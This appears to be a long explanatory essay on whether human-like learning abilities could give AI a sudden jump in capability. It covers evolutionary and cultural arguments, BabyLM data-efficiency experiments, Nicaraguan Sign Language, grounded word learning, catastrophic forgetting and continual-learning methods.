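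Byrnes objects that transmission is only part of the process. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he argues that progress requires people to generate and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data, because they can tell which ideas make sense. Byrnes wrote that the AI models then available to the public could absorb and pass on human knowledge but could not do the whole cycle to any significant degree. He expects a large change when AI can.

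That claim now needs narrowing. Byrnes could write at the time that AI had not independently proved any long-standing conjecture, but by late 2026 it had proved many. Software such as Lean can do the selecting in mathematics, but most subjects have no equivalent. Byrnes also agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He prefers to compare the genome to a program's code and a person's lifetime of learning to a training run. Under that comparison, the relevant fact about humans is how much they have learned since their brains stopped changing much.

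### Individuals or groups

Humans have built nuclear reactors and chimpanzees have not, but no human has built one alone. AI Impacts asks whether humans owe their success to far better individual minds or to language and other ways of sharing innovations. The answer affects what an AI developer would have to build. If the success comes from better individual minds, a better learning algorithm could produce a similar gain in a single system. If it comes from sharing innovations, the system might also need many copies that learn from one another, and time for their discoveries to accumulate.

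Herrmann and colleagues found that young children outdid chimpanzees only on social tasks. This is some evidence that the human advantage comes more from groups than from individual ability, but young children are a poor guide to what an adult mind can do. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that individual ability and communication depend on each other. He wrote that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain.

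He also considered a more serious objection to the evolutionary argument, that humans may have benefited from crossing a threshold that any mind can cross only once, such as becoming able to accumulate knowledge at all. AI systems that learn from human writing would already be past it and would not get the same benefit again. Yudkowsky replied that humans may have barely crossed the threshold. People pass on skills slowly and with many mistakes, while an AI could copy everything it knows into thousands of others. The printing press also brought large gains long after people had begun to speak and write.

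But he acknowledged that going from no shared knowledge to 1 percent might still matter more than going from 1 percent to 99. Nobody has measured these returns, so we can't use the argument to estimate how much better sharing would help AI. Copying a model's weights is already easy, so developers have had much of this advantage for years without AI making a leap as large as the one humans made.

### The long wait for farming

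Archaeological evidence helps us judge how sudden the human change was. The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old. People began to farm about 12,000 years ago and to write a little over 5,000 years ago. Everyone therefore lived by hunting and gathering for about 96 percent of the species' existence.

Whether that counts as sudden depends on the timescale. Alexander makes a comparison he calls forced. He scales evolutionary history, starting 500 million years ago, to the history of AI, starting in 1955. The seven million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees become about one year of AI research. On the same scale, *Homo sapiens* appeared about two weeks ago, farming began about 15 hours ago, and writing began six or seven hours ago. But humans lived for more than 10,000 generations before they began farming.

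The delay counts against any account in which a change in the brain immediately produced modern achievements. It has several possible explanations:

- Early humans needed a very long time to accumulate enough knowledge, as Pope's account would suggest.
- Farming was impractical in the cold and unstable climate of the last ice age. People in several parts of the world took it up independently within a few thousand years of its end.
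- The brain went on changing after the skeleton looked modern. Fossil skulls preserve the brain's size and shape but not its wiring. However, living peoples whose ancestors separated more than 100,000 years ago all learn complex languages and can learn modern science, so any essential change probably came before then.

Hanson sees the same history as a series of changes in the rate of growth. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* quotes his dates of about 2 million years ago for humans, 10,000 for farming and 200 for industry. The two most recent accelerations came from new ways of living and working, without a new kind of brain, so a large change in what a species can do need not start with a change in its members' minds.

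An AI that learned as people do might not face the same delay. Early humans had no libraries, but a new system could start with everything people have written since. Today's language models have already been trained on much of that text, though. The important question is how much more a better learner could get from it, which we cannot determine from the archaeological record.

### What would settle the argument

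Each position predicts something that researchers could in principle look for:

- Yudkowsky would gain support if geneticists found a few changes in how the human brain learns that explain human ability across many fields. An AI experiment could provide stronger evidence if a small change in design, with the same data and compute, greatly improved a model in many subjects at once.
- Byrnes needs someone to work out the cortex's learning algorithm and show that a program using it can learn language, vision and movement without a separate design for each.
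- Christiano needs evidence that better cultural skills would have done little for the survival of individual chimpanzees or early humans. He would also gain support if AI kept becoming more useful, without a large jump, until it could do everything people do.
- Pope needs evidence that the abilities of individual humans rose gradually while the knowledge they passed on rose steeply. If a more human-like learner got no more out of existing text than a transformer does, that would also count in his favour.

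AI Impacts says it would take the evolutionary argument more seriously if individual humans proved radically better than apes at particular mental abilities, and if those abilities explained more of human success than shared innovation did. It would also want to know how plausible it is that evolution had been selecting for those abilities, at least indirectly. Biologists are unlikely to answer these questions soon. Ngo imagines breeding chimpanzees for cultural skills and thinks they would plausibly acquire useful ones, but he allows a few thousand years for it, whereas researchers can compare two neural networks in weeks.

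## Learning a language from as little input as a child gets

A child hears at most about 100 million words by early adolescence. A large language model may train on 15 trillion tokens, or around 11 trillion words, which is roughly 100,000 times as many. This difference in data efficiency, meaning how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience, is one of the best reasons to think that people have a way of learning that AI lacks. Researchers can easily study the difference by training a neural network on as much language as a child hears and testing what it learns.

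The ratio is only a rough measure of how much better children learn. The model also learns chemistry, law, programming and dozens of languages from its 11 trillion words, and no child learns all that from 100 million. Children also learn from more than words. They see what people are talking about, pick it up, ask for it and get an answer. Evolution may also have prepared their brains for language. "AI systems process data ... but children really live it," the psychologist Caroline Rowland says in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*.

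In other ways the ratio understates how much more input the model needs. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites evidence that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after only about 50 million words. A child also hears each sentence once, whereas the small models in such studies usually train on their text three to ten times. People can replay what they remember, but nobody knows how much repetition that adds.

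### Training on a child's share of text

In the BabyLM challenge, held every year since 2023, participants train a model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Since 2025, a model may go through its training text at most ten times. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) explains that dozens of repetitions would be unrealistic for a child and had favoured teams with more computing power. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

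The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences like "These books are heavy" and "These books is heavy". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent. Individual people score about 90 percent. The best small model in Bazin and colleagues' review, GPT-BERT, won in 2024. It scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million.

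GPT-BERT is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks using the words on either side. A GPT-2 model, trained only to predict the next word, scored 75 percent after 100 million words. GPT-BERT's better training method produced a higher score with a tenth of the text. The comparison somewhat overstates its advantage, because there was no limit on how many times it could be trained on the same text, and a third of that text came from a collection written by a much larger model.

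If ten times more text added another five points, GPT-BERT would match an individual person at about a billion words, which is 20 times what a five-year-old has heard. That gap is far smaller than a 100,000-fold one. But this extrapolation is rough and covers mostly common grammar, and the models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear.

Forming questions is the classic example of a skill children learn from little evidence. To turn "The boy who is smiling can sing" into a question, English speakers move "can" to the front because it is the main clause's auxiliary verb. A learner who moved the first auxiliary verb instead would produce "Is the boy who smiling can sing?" Both rules work for "The boy can sing", and children hear few sentences that distinguish them. Chomsky argued from cases like this that children must be born with constraints on the grammars they consider.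 In the studies that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, GPT-2 models scored barely above chance at forming questions, and they did no better when trained on 50 million words than on 10 million.

Bazin and colleagues conclude that small models haven't refuted Chomsky, although their failures don't prove him right either. Wilcox (2025) is more positive and thinks the first challenge showed that models can learn robust rules from about as much text as a human gets, though not yet in a way that resembles how a child learns.

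Small models also seem to respond to different things in their input than children do. GPT-2 models got the same BLiMP score whether they trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or the same amount of Wikipedia. Putting simple sentences before complex ones has not reliably helped either. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models and children learn differently. The evidence is inconclusive because researchers disagree about how much children depend on speech addressed to them. Tsimane children in Bolivia, for example, hear very little of it and still learn to talk.

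In 2025, participants could also train models with pictures or with feedback from a larger "teacher" model. The table gives average scores on language tests, in percent. The baselines are models that the organisers trained for comparison.

| What the model learned from | Best new entry | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million words | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| 10 million words | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Words and pictures | 49.0 | 55.8 |
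| Words and a teacher | 54.4 | 54.1 |

In the 100-million-word track, no new entry beat GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained under the ten-pass limit. The winning entry was a diffusion model, which learns by restoring text with many words missing. In the 10-million-word track, the winner chose which words to hide based on which were hardest for the model to predict. Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between compute and scores in these two tracks, so the results depended more on the method than on the amount of compute.

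In 2026 Qiushi Engine, an AI system built at Zhejiang University, carried out its own research for the 10-million-word track, reading the literature, running experiments and training models. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of its models led the public leaderboard on 8 September. The system had rewritten passages more compactly to make room for other material, and hidden nearby clues so that the model had to use information from earlier in the passage.

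The lead was small, at 42.25 overall against 41.80 for the best model from another team. Leading entries scored between 67 and 73 percent on BLiMP, lower than GPT-BERT had scored before the limit on passes. On a test of everyday physical knowledge they scored between 36 and 41, where guessing would give 37.5. Automated research had improved the record, but the models were still far less efficient learners than a child.

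### Using more compute when text is scarce

Large developers also have reason to care about data efficiency, because the compute they use for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by about 3 percent. If both rates continued for five years, developers would have about 1,000 times as much compute but only 16 percent more text.

The simplest way to train on limited text is to repeat it. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier research which found that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text, but that the benefit then falls quickly. With too many passes, a model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Larger models do this more easily.

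Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how best to train on 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. The first of their two changes to standard practice was to make weight decay about 30 times stronger than usual. Weight decay constantly pulls every weight towards zero, which discourages memorising. With this change, error kept falling as models grew, and the fitted curve levelled off at 3.43.

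The second change was to train several models separately and average their predictions. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns from the same text, so together they predict better than any one of them. Together, three models with 300 million weights each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The team estimated that standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to match a larger group of bigger models.

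Running many models takes a lot of compute, but a single small model trained to imitate eight others kept 83 percent of the benefit of averaging. The approach also worked on mathematical text, where models trained on 4 billion tokens outperformed one trained on 73 billion.

A fivefold saving is substantial for methods that require no new architecture. But even five such savings in a row would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 3,700, well short of 100,000. The estimate also assumes unlimited compute, whereas a child's brain runs on about as much power as a light bulb.

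### The language that deaf children created in Nicaragua

Children can also acquire more grammar than anyone has shown them. Until around 1980, deaf children in Nicaragua had little contact with one another. Each had invented gestures to use at home, but their hearing relatives did not reply with them. When new schools brought the children together, they developed a shared set of signs, and the younger children who joined them turned it into a full language.

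One change was that signers began consistently making signs off to one side to show which person or thing an action involved. Successive groups of children made this part of the grammar systematic in under two decades. The changes came from children aged ten and under, not from adults.

Byrnes uses this case in *Foom & Doom 1* to argue that imitation is the wrong way to think about human learning. A language model trained from scratch on data with no grammatical language would not begin to produce grammar, but the Nicaraguan children did. Byrnes also argues that people who fail to understand someone usually notice and say "huh?", whereas a system that learns by imitation is trained to produce what others would say in the same situation.

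He concludes that imitating text makes AI useful quickly but limits it to roughly what people already know. Reinforcement learning has since taken language models past that limit in mathematics. His argument therefore applies better to training on text than to language models in general.

The best objection to his use of the Nicaraguan case is that the children had something to learn from, and no child invented the whole language alone. According to *Creation through Contact*, deaf people first developed a pidgin, the kind of irregular system that arises between people with no common language. Very young children then used the pidgin as their input and filled in what was missing. *Convergence and Emergence* (2026) compares people who had only home gestures with three successive groups of signers, and describes changes in pointing, questions and the use of space.

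The children also had one another to communicate with. The psychologist Marie Coppola and the linguist Diane Brentari told Serious Science that a language is likely to form once even 10 or 20 people can communicate regularly. The model in Byrnes's thought experiment has no partners and no reason to communicate. A fairer test would put many networks together, reward them for informing one another, and keep adding new networks that learn from the signals already in use.

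This objection weakens the contrast but doesn't remove it. The youngest children made an irregular system more regular, while a network trained to predict irregular text mainly learns how often each irregularity occurs. The added regularity came from the children, and *Creation through Contact* attributes it to innate expectations about language. If that is correct, the case supports a specialised ability for grammar rather than the general learning algorithm that Byrnes believes the brain uses.

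### What a more efficient learner might need

A learner with a built-in bias towards grammar would need less data, because the bias would rule out most wrong rules before learning begins. A child with such a bias would never consider moving the first verb in the sentence about the smiling boy. Developers don't have to write the grammar in by hand. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026), a BabyLM entry, the network trains first on structured material other than language, such as piano music, and then on text. The first stage is meant to give the network a bias towards patterns within patterns that carries over to language.

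The architecture can supply a bias too. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), part of the network passes on how two words are related, whereas an ordinary transformer passes on information about the other word itself. The model beat a GPT-2 baseline on eight of nine tests. It also had the highest score in the 100-million-word track on a test of basic world knowledge, but that score was only 59.5 percent, and guessing would get 50. These biases help, but they haven't brought models near human performance. A first stage of training on music or artificial data also has to improve the model more than the methods Kim and colleagues tested would with the same compute.

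A second possibility is that words are much easier to learn when the learner can see what they refer to. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University tested this in 2024 with 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Their network turned each video frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training made the lists more similar when the frame and the utterance occurred together, and less similar when they did not. After enough examples, the list for "ball" was similar to the lists for images of balls.

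Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s Perspective, Using Headcam Footage* describes how researchers tested the network by giving it a word and four images. It chose the right image about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. So a fairly general network can learn some words from part of one child's experience. But it learned mostly the names of visible objects, and matching "ball" to a picture is much simpler than using the word in a sentence.

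*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) extended the work to three children. Automatic transcription provided seven times as much data, and networks trained on each child's recordings again learned to match words with images.

Later work has shown that parents talk about things that are out of sight, and that the camera often shows a dozen objects when someone names one. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a system that first picks out separate objects, follows them for a short time before and after each utterance, and then matches the utterance to the whole group of candidates. This design builds in another bias, the assumption that the world contains lasting objects.

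Results so far are mixed. In *BabyVLM-V2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a compact model from scratch that beat the much larger GPT-4o on some of ten tasks adapted from assessments of young children. In *EgoBabyVLM Challenge*, Lin, Rust and colleagues invite others to train models solely on about 863 hours of infants' head-camera video, to close the remaining gap with models trained on web data.

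Sight and hearing can't explain everything about how children learn words. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (2025) reports that toddlers born blind say words for things they can only hear about, and that deaf toddlers say or sign words for sounds. The children must learn at least those words from language itself or through their other senses.

A caregiver might also help by responding to what the child has just tried to say. The best 2025 entry using this kind of feedback had a small model complete stories and trained it by reinforcement learning on a larger model's scores for coherence, readability and creativity. This barely improved on the baseline, and Charpentier and colleagues judged interaction less effective so far than ordinary training on text. The larger model had learned from trillions of words, so even a large gain would not have shown that a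 network can learn efficiently from a child's experience alone.

The format of conversation isn't enough either. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), a model trained only on dialogue got better at picking a fitting reply but did worse on most standard tests. Neither experiment comes close to a child's conversations with a parent who knows the child, sees what the child is looking at and cares whether they understand each other.

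The last candidate, which follows from the sequence hypothesis, is a small learner that stores recurring sequences as units and combines them. After hearing "the dog" in many sentences, it would need to learn only once that units like this can come before "ran". It would then learn something about a class of sentences from each new one it heard.

The BabyLM entry closest to this proposal is *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026). Most language models use a fixed list of word pieces that developers compile before training. The models in this paper learn how to divide words while they learn to predict text, and might learn to split "walked" into "walk" and "ed". They do not build phrases from words in the same explicit way, so they test only a small part of the proposal. Of the four candidates, this proposal has the least evidence for or against it from language models.

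### Better models or cheaper ones

For English grammar, closing the gap would mainly reduce costs, because large models already write grammatical English. It would matter more for languages with little written text. The BabyBabelLM collection covers more than 45 languages, but Bazin and colleagues note that those in its lowest tier have only about a million words each. Money can't quickly expand that to a trillion words, so a model that learned as efficiently as a child would allow progress in these languages that more chips could not.

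The same applies to the strongest models if good text runs out while compute keeps growing. A method that got five times as much from each word would then help as much as having five times as much text. How much that would improve the models depends on what the extra text would have taught them. They might gain little from another trillion words of ordinary web pages, but could gain a lot by learning more from the few detailed accounts of a rare disease.

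At present, models trained on very little text also lack some abilities altogether. Large models can learn a new task from a few examples in their input, without any change to their weights. The parts of a transformer that make this possible appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, according to research that Charpentier and colleagues cite. The organisers tried to test BabyLM models with such examples and found that it did not work reliably.

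The value of copying children's efficiency depends on whether it is specific to language. An innate bias towards grammar would do little to help a model learn medicine or engineering, but a general way of getting more from each experience could help it learn a new field from a handful of documents. The mathematical results of Kim and colleagues suggest that some gains carry over to other subjects, but those gains came from heavier use of familiar methods, not from anything modelled on children. Researchers could test whether a more childlike learner keeps its advantage over an ordinary transformer by giving both a small amount of text on another subject, such as chemistry.

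## Learning from what one is told, and keeping it

A clerk starts work in the refunds department of an online shop. According to the manual, refunds above £500 need a second signature. In her first week, she approves three refunds of £200 on the same order, and her supervisor tells her that the limit applies to the order as a whole. She doesn't make that mistake again, and a year later she designs a refund form that adds up earlier payments. Her learning took several steps:

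- She understood the rule.
- She noticed what it left unclear, such as whether postage counts towards the £500, and asked.
- She connected the correction with something she already knew, that people split payments to stay under a limit.
- She turned the rule into a habit of checking earlier refunds before approving a new one.
- She still remembered the correction after learning hundreds of other things about the job.
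- She used it to make something new.

Language models can do much of this while the manual and the correction are in their input. They have far more trouble keeping a lesson once that text is gone, and a model that loses its lessons can't build on them in the cumulative way Russell described.

### With the manual in the input

*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) tested models on invented facts, which they could not have already known. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. To answer whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, a model has to combine this fact with what it already knows about liquid nitrogen. With such facts in its input, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights reached exactly the right conclusion on 83 percent of the questions that required applying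 a fact or combining it with other knowledge. So even a small model can understand a new statement and connect it with what it already knows.

Models can also learn a skill from a description, at least for a while. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, gave models material on Manchu and Kalamang, two languages missing from their training data, and asked them to translate phrases into English. Ordinary in-context learning worked when a model was given one language at a time. When it was given both in sequence, its performance fell most of the way back to its level without any material.

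The weights stay fixed, so the model loses whatever it has picked up when the conversation ends. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. A model working as the clerk would need the supervisor's correction in its input every morning.

### The same fact in the weights

Training the model on the manual instead may not be enough. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that required "B is A", which they called the reversal curse. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33 percent of the time. A model has little trouble with the reverse if "A is B" is in its input.

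Lampinen and colleagues, in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), gave language models the same information either in their input or through training. The models generally drew more flexible conclusions from the information when it was in their input. Training worked better when the team first had a model draw conclusions from the material in its input and then added those conclusions to the training text.

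The fullest picture from 2026 comes from an experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, who trained Qwen3 on twenty invented facts, one after another, and then asked about the first nineteen. In one version, the training text for each fact repeated a single statement in two formats. In the other, it consisted of 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. The model trained on repeated statements answered 1 percent of the questions correctly, while the model trained on varied examples answered 46 percent correctly.

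Varied examples also helped the model use a fact immediately after learning it. When trained on repeated statements instead, it could often recite the fact but not answer a question that required using it, and eight times as much training did not reliably help. In the same way, a clerk might be able to quote the rule about second signatures but not see that it applies to the order on her desk.

To find out what helps the model retain a fact, the team then taught it one fact followed by ten others. The table shows the percentage of questions about the first fact that the model still answered correctly.

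| Training on the ten later facts | Original fact taught by repetition | Original fact taught by varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Varied examples | 47.8 | 44.2 |

Whether the model retained the original fact depended on how it learned everything afterwards, while how it had learned the fact itself made no clear difference. One possible reason is that training on a single repeated sentence changes the weights more than training on varied text does, and larger changes do more damage. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this.

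Even when the model could no longer answer any question about a fact, the statement of that fact typically kept 69 percent of the probability it had gained in training. The model had apparently lost access to the fact more than the fact itself, although the team did not show that the fact could be recovered. About 69 percent of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later, which is relevant to whether models notice what they don't know.

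Even with varied examples, the training lowered the model's average score on 100 unrelated questions, mostly in mathematics and general knowledge, from 81 to 62 percent. The experiment was unusually demanding because most of the facts contradicted what the model had already learned. The leading models are also far larger than the ones tested. But the model was taught only twenty facts, far fewer than a clerk learns in her first week.

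### Why new learning damages old

Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a network stores many things in the same weights. Take a network with two inputs and two weights, whose output is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the network has learned to output 1 when both inputs are 1, with both weights at 0.5. It is then trained to output 0 when only the first input is 1. This training changes w₁ to 0 but leaves w₂ at 0.5, because the second input is 0 in the new example. The network's output for the old example therefore falls from 1 to 0.5. Weights of 0 and 1 would fit both examples, and training would find them if it alternated between the two. This is why the standard remedy is to mix old material into new training, but a company that downloads someone else's model usually doesn't have the old material.

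O'Neill and colleagues tried another method, which limits how much each new update overlaps with earlier ones. It cut the measured overlap by more than half, but accuracy on earlier facts hardly changed, at 46.7 percent with the method and 44.4 percent without it.

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to a more specific cause. At each step of training, the learning algorithm raises the probability of the word that came next and slightly lowers the probability of all the others. If a word never occurs in the new text, the algorithm only ever lowers it. Each push is tiny, but Adam, a widely used training algorithm, divides each push by its typical recent size:

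change in weight = learning rate × average push / (typical size of push + ε)

Dividing a steady push of 0.000001 by itself gives 1, so the weight moves as far as if the push had been large. A small constant, ε, is added to the divisor, normally just to prevent division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, the same push moves the weight only about a hundredth as far. Raising ε for the model's output layer alone removed between 39 and 68 percent of the forgetting in seven settings, with models of up to 12 billion weights, and did not make the new learning worse. The change takes one line of code and reduces a problem that many people regard as fundamental, but it works only where the new text leaves out much of the model's vocabulary.

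Networks trained for a long time can also develop the opposite problem, loss of plasticity, which makes them worse at learning anything new. In a 2023 paper, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained a network on 2,000 tasks in succession, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy on the current task fell from 89 percent early on to 77 percent on the last, about what a much simpler network without hidden layers can achieve. Sutton's explanation is that a network's random starting weights give training a variety of features to build on, and long training uses up this variety.

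### Keeping notes

The simplest remedy works without changing the model's weights. The model writes down what it has learned, stores the notes in a file, and reads the relevant ones before the next task. This is easier when the model can take longer inputs, because more notes fit.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of learning over time, all using the same Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights. Two of them keep notes. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions based on its mistakes, and ACE has the model add and remove entries in a playbook. The model had to learn to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then about biology.

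GEPA learned quickly, improving by almost 40 percent on the finance questions during the finance stage, but after the biology stage its performance on them was almost back where it had started. ACE showed a similar rise and fall. Something like catastrophic forgetting can evidently happen with notes too, as advice for the current task crowds out or conflicts with advice for earlier ones. A more capable model might organise its notes better. The playbook also did well when the model worked inside a web application and its earlier actions changed what it faced next. Both the playbook and training the weights beat the same model without notes on chains of tasks of every length, though success still declined as the chains grew longer.

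A form of self-distillation preserved the three skills best. It was the only method that ended with all three scores at or above their starting levels. As the model learned each new task, training also pulled its predictions towards those it had made before.

The clerk also has to update what she knows. If the limit goes up to £750, she has to replace that one rule and leave the rest alone. The methods ranked differently when the team tested them on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Those that preserved old knowledge well had trouble replacing outdated facts, a problem the researchers call catastrophic memorising. Reinforcement learning was best at updating facts, but it was sensitive to errors in the reward. None of the eight methods was best at both updating facts and preserving old knowledge.

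### Study material that a model writes for itself

If varied examples work so much better than repetition, a model could write its own. In Behrouz and colleagues' sleep method, the model does this when it is not serving users. In a stage they call dreaming, it writes practice material about what it has recently read and then trains on that material. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing material that helps.

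In tests of the method, the model had to answer questions about encyclopedia passages without seeing the passages again. SEAL, an earlier system, also writes its own study material.

| Method | Correct after one passage (%) | Correct after 200 passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Training on the passage alone | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, with an ordinary transformer's two levels of memory | 48.1 | 44.3 |
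| Sleep, with four levels of memory | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Sleep, without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Training on the passage alone achieved almost nothing. Material the model wrote itself accounted for most of the improvement, and the new memory design added only one or two percentage points. On this test, the gain came more from a better training method than from a new architecture. Even the best version got about half the questions wrong. A person who had just studied a short passage would probably do much better. Google presented the method on its research blog in October 2026, in *The sleep framework*.

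### Weights that change during use

A more direct approach is to let the weights change while the model works. In test-time training, the model briefly trains on each new input before answering. In Behrouz and colleagues' test of eight abstract puzzles, this raised a small model's success rate from 0 to 10 percent, while the sleep method reached 80 percent. The changes usually last only as long as the input, so the clerk would still forget the correction by the next morning. *CLaaS* (2026) instead keeps the changes. It stores experiences from real use, including the feedback that followed, and replays them as it updates the weights.

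Nested Learning, introduced by Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues in 2025, updates different parts of the network at different rates. In their description, an ordinary transformer has only two rates. Attention, the part that compares positions in the text, responds to every new word but keeps nothing afterwards, while the layers that hold long-term knowledge never change after training. The new design adds a chain of layers with rates between these two, each updating after a fixed number of steps. One might change every 100 words, the next every 10,000 and the last every million. Each update adds up the corrections from all the steps since the previous one.

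In such a network, the fast layer could learn the supervisor's correction within minutes. If it later overwrote the correction while learning about parking, a slower layer might still hold the correction and could pass it back. The sleep method adds a stage that unlocks unused weights in the slower layers and trains them to reproduce what the fast ones have learned. In the language test, models with three rounds of this consolidation did nearly as well after studying Manchu and Kalamang in sequence as after studying each separately. This is the most encouraging result for a new architecture, because ordinary in-context learning lost most of its gains in the same test, but a sequence of two languages is very short.

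### Oak Lab

Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks the field needs to start again from better algorithms. In 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab, a company in Toronto. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* quotes his view that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient". In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and described a two-part cure.

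The first is to give every weight its own learning rate, which Sutton calls a step size, and have the network learn these step sizes too. In IDBD, an older algorithm of Sutton's, a weight's step size grows if successive examples push the weight in the same direction and shrinks if the pushes cancel out. Most weights would end up with tiny step sizes, so learning something new would barely change them. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, Oak Lab's first research post reports that a version for neural networks learned the real pattern in noisy data where standard training fitted the noise.

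The other part is continual backpropagation, which Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. Backpropagation is the usual way to work out how much each weight contributed to an error. The continual version also replaces a few little-used units with new ones with random weights, which keeps the network's units varied. On the long series of image tasks, it prevented the decline seen with ordinary training.

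Those tests used small networks, and nobody has yet shown that the two parts together let a large language model learn for months without forgetting. Javed also says that developers would have to train a new model from scratch rather than apply the algorithms to an existing one, because the model has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge. He expects results to get worse before they get better, which he thinks will deter large companies with products to sell.

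### Does continual learning need an invention?

Sutton and Javed say that it does. Javed calls the problem "absolutely an algorithmic gap", because updating all of a model's weights after a single example damages what the model has already learned. The blog post *Continual Learning* draws a similar conclusion from a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who scored AI models on a range of human mental abilities and gave them about zero for storing long-term memories. The post also distinguishes storing experiences from learning from them. A household robot with a notebook could record which plants it watered last week, but it would not get better at looking after plants.

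The opposing view is that developers already have a workable substitute. One of the interviewers suggested to Sutton and Javed that general skills belong in the weights and details about a particular user or job belong in notes. Frequent retraining can then move the most useful lessons into the weights. The coding company Cursor does something like this. As Javed understands it, Cursor collects data from many users of its autocomplete model and updates the weights in one batch. He accepts that this is continual learning, but objects that a person who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else teaching it.

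Much of the disagreement depends on what a job requires someone to learn. The rule about split refunds fits in one line of a notebook. But after a year, the clerk may also have learned to recognize suspicious claims without being able to explain how. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first cannot walk. Over two or three years, they learn to walk again by watching their feet, and written instructions would not replace that practice. Notes and retraining therefore seem adequate for rules, facts and procedures, but doubtful for skills that come from long practice in one place. Retraining can teach such skills if many users need them, but not if only one office does.

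The claim that researchers have made no progress is out of date. *Continual Learning* argued that nobody could forecast when AI would acquire the ability, since there was no upward trend to extend. The 2026 experiments produced scores well above zero, and several of the gains came from modest changes, such as varied training text or a different constant in Adam. That makes gradual improvement more plausible than it seemed in 2025. An invention could still do much better, because even the successful methods have so far handled only a few tasks or a few dozen facts in sequence.

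### Many copies learning at once

People have to teach each new clerk separately. An AI that could learn on the job could run as thousands of copies and combine what they learned. Suppose the refunds job has 10,000 different lessons, all equally common, and a worker meets ten a day at random. A thousand copies would have 10,000 such encounters on the first day, covering about 63 percent of the lessons. A single worker would need 1,000 working days, or about four years, to cover as many.

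Pooling is worth little, however, if the model forgets. If each new lesson leaves an old one intact with probability r, the number of lessons the model can hold levels off at

1 / (1 − r)

which is the formula that described how long a skill lasts in a culture that copies it imperfectly. If half of all lessons survive ten later ones, r is about 0.93 and the model never holds more than about 15 at a time. That is roughly the level of retention O'Neill and colleagues found with varied examples. If half survive 1,000 later lessons, the limit is about 1,440. Sending such models thousands of lessons a day would be almost pointless in the first case and very valuable in the second. This is the best reason to expect an abrupt effect from success at continual learning, since an improvement in memory would suddenly make the experience of every copy useful.

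Several things would make the jump smaller. Copies can already share notes, and companies such as Cursor pool data from users, so some of the benefit has arrived. Some experience also depends on events that more copies can't bring forward, such as the end of the financial year. Combining changes to weights may be harder than combining notes, because copies that have worked as accountants and as therapists will have changed the same weights in different ways, and some of what they learned will be confidential. Sutton expects people to copy trained agents and let them keep learning, but he and Javed picture many separate minds with different experiences, since no single system could learn everything.

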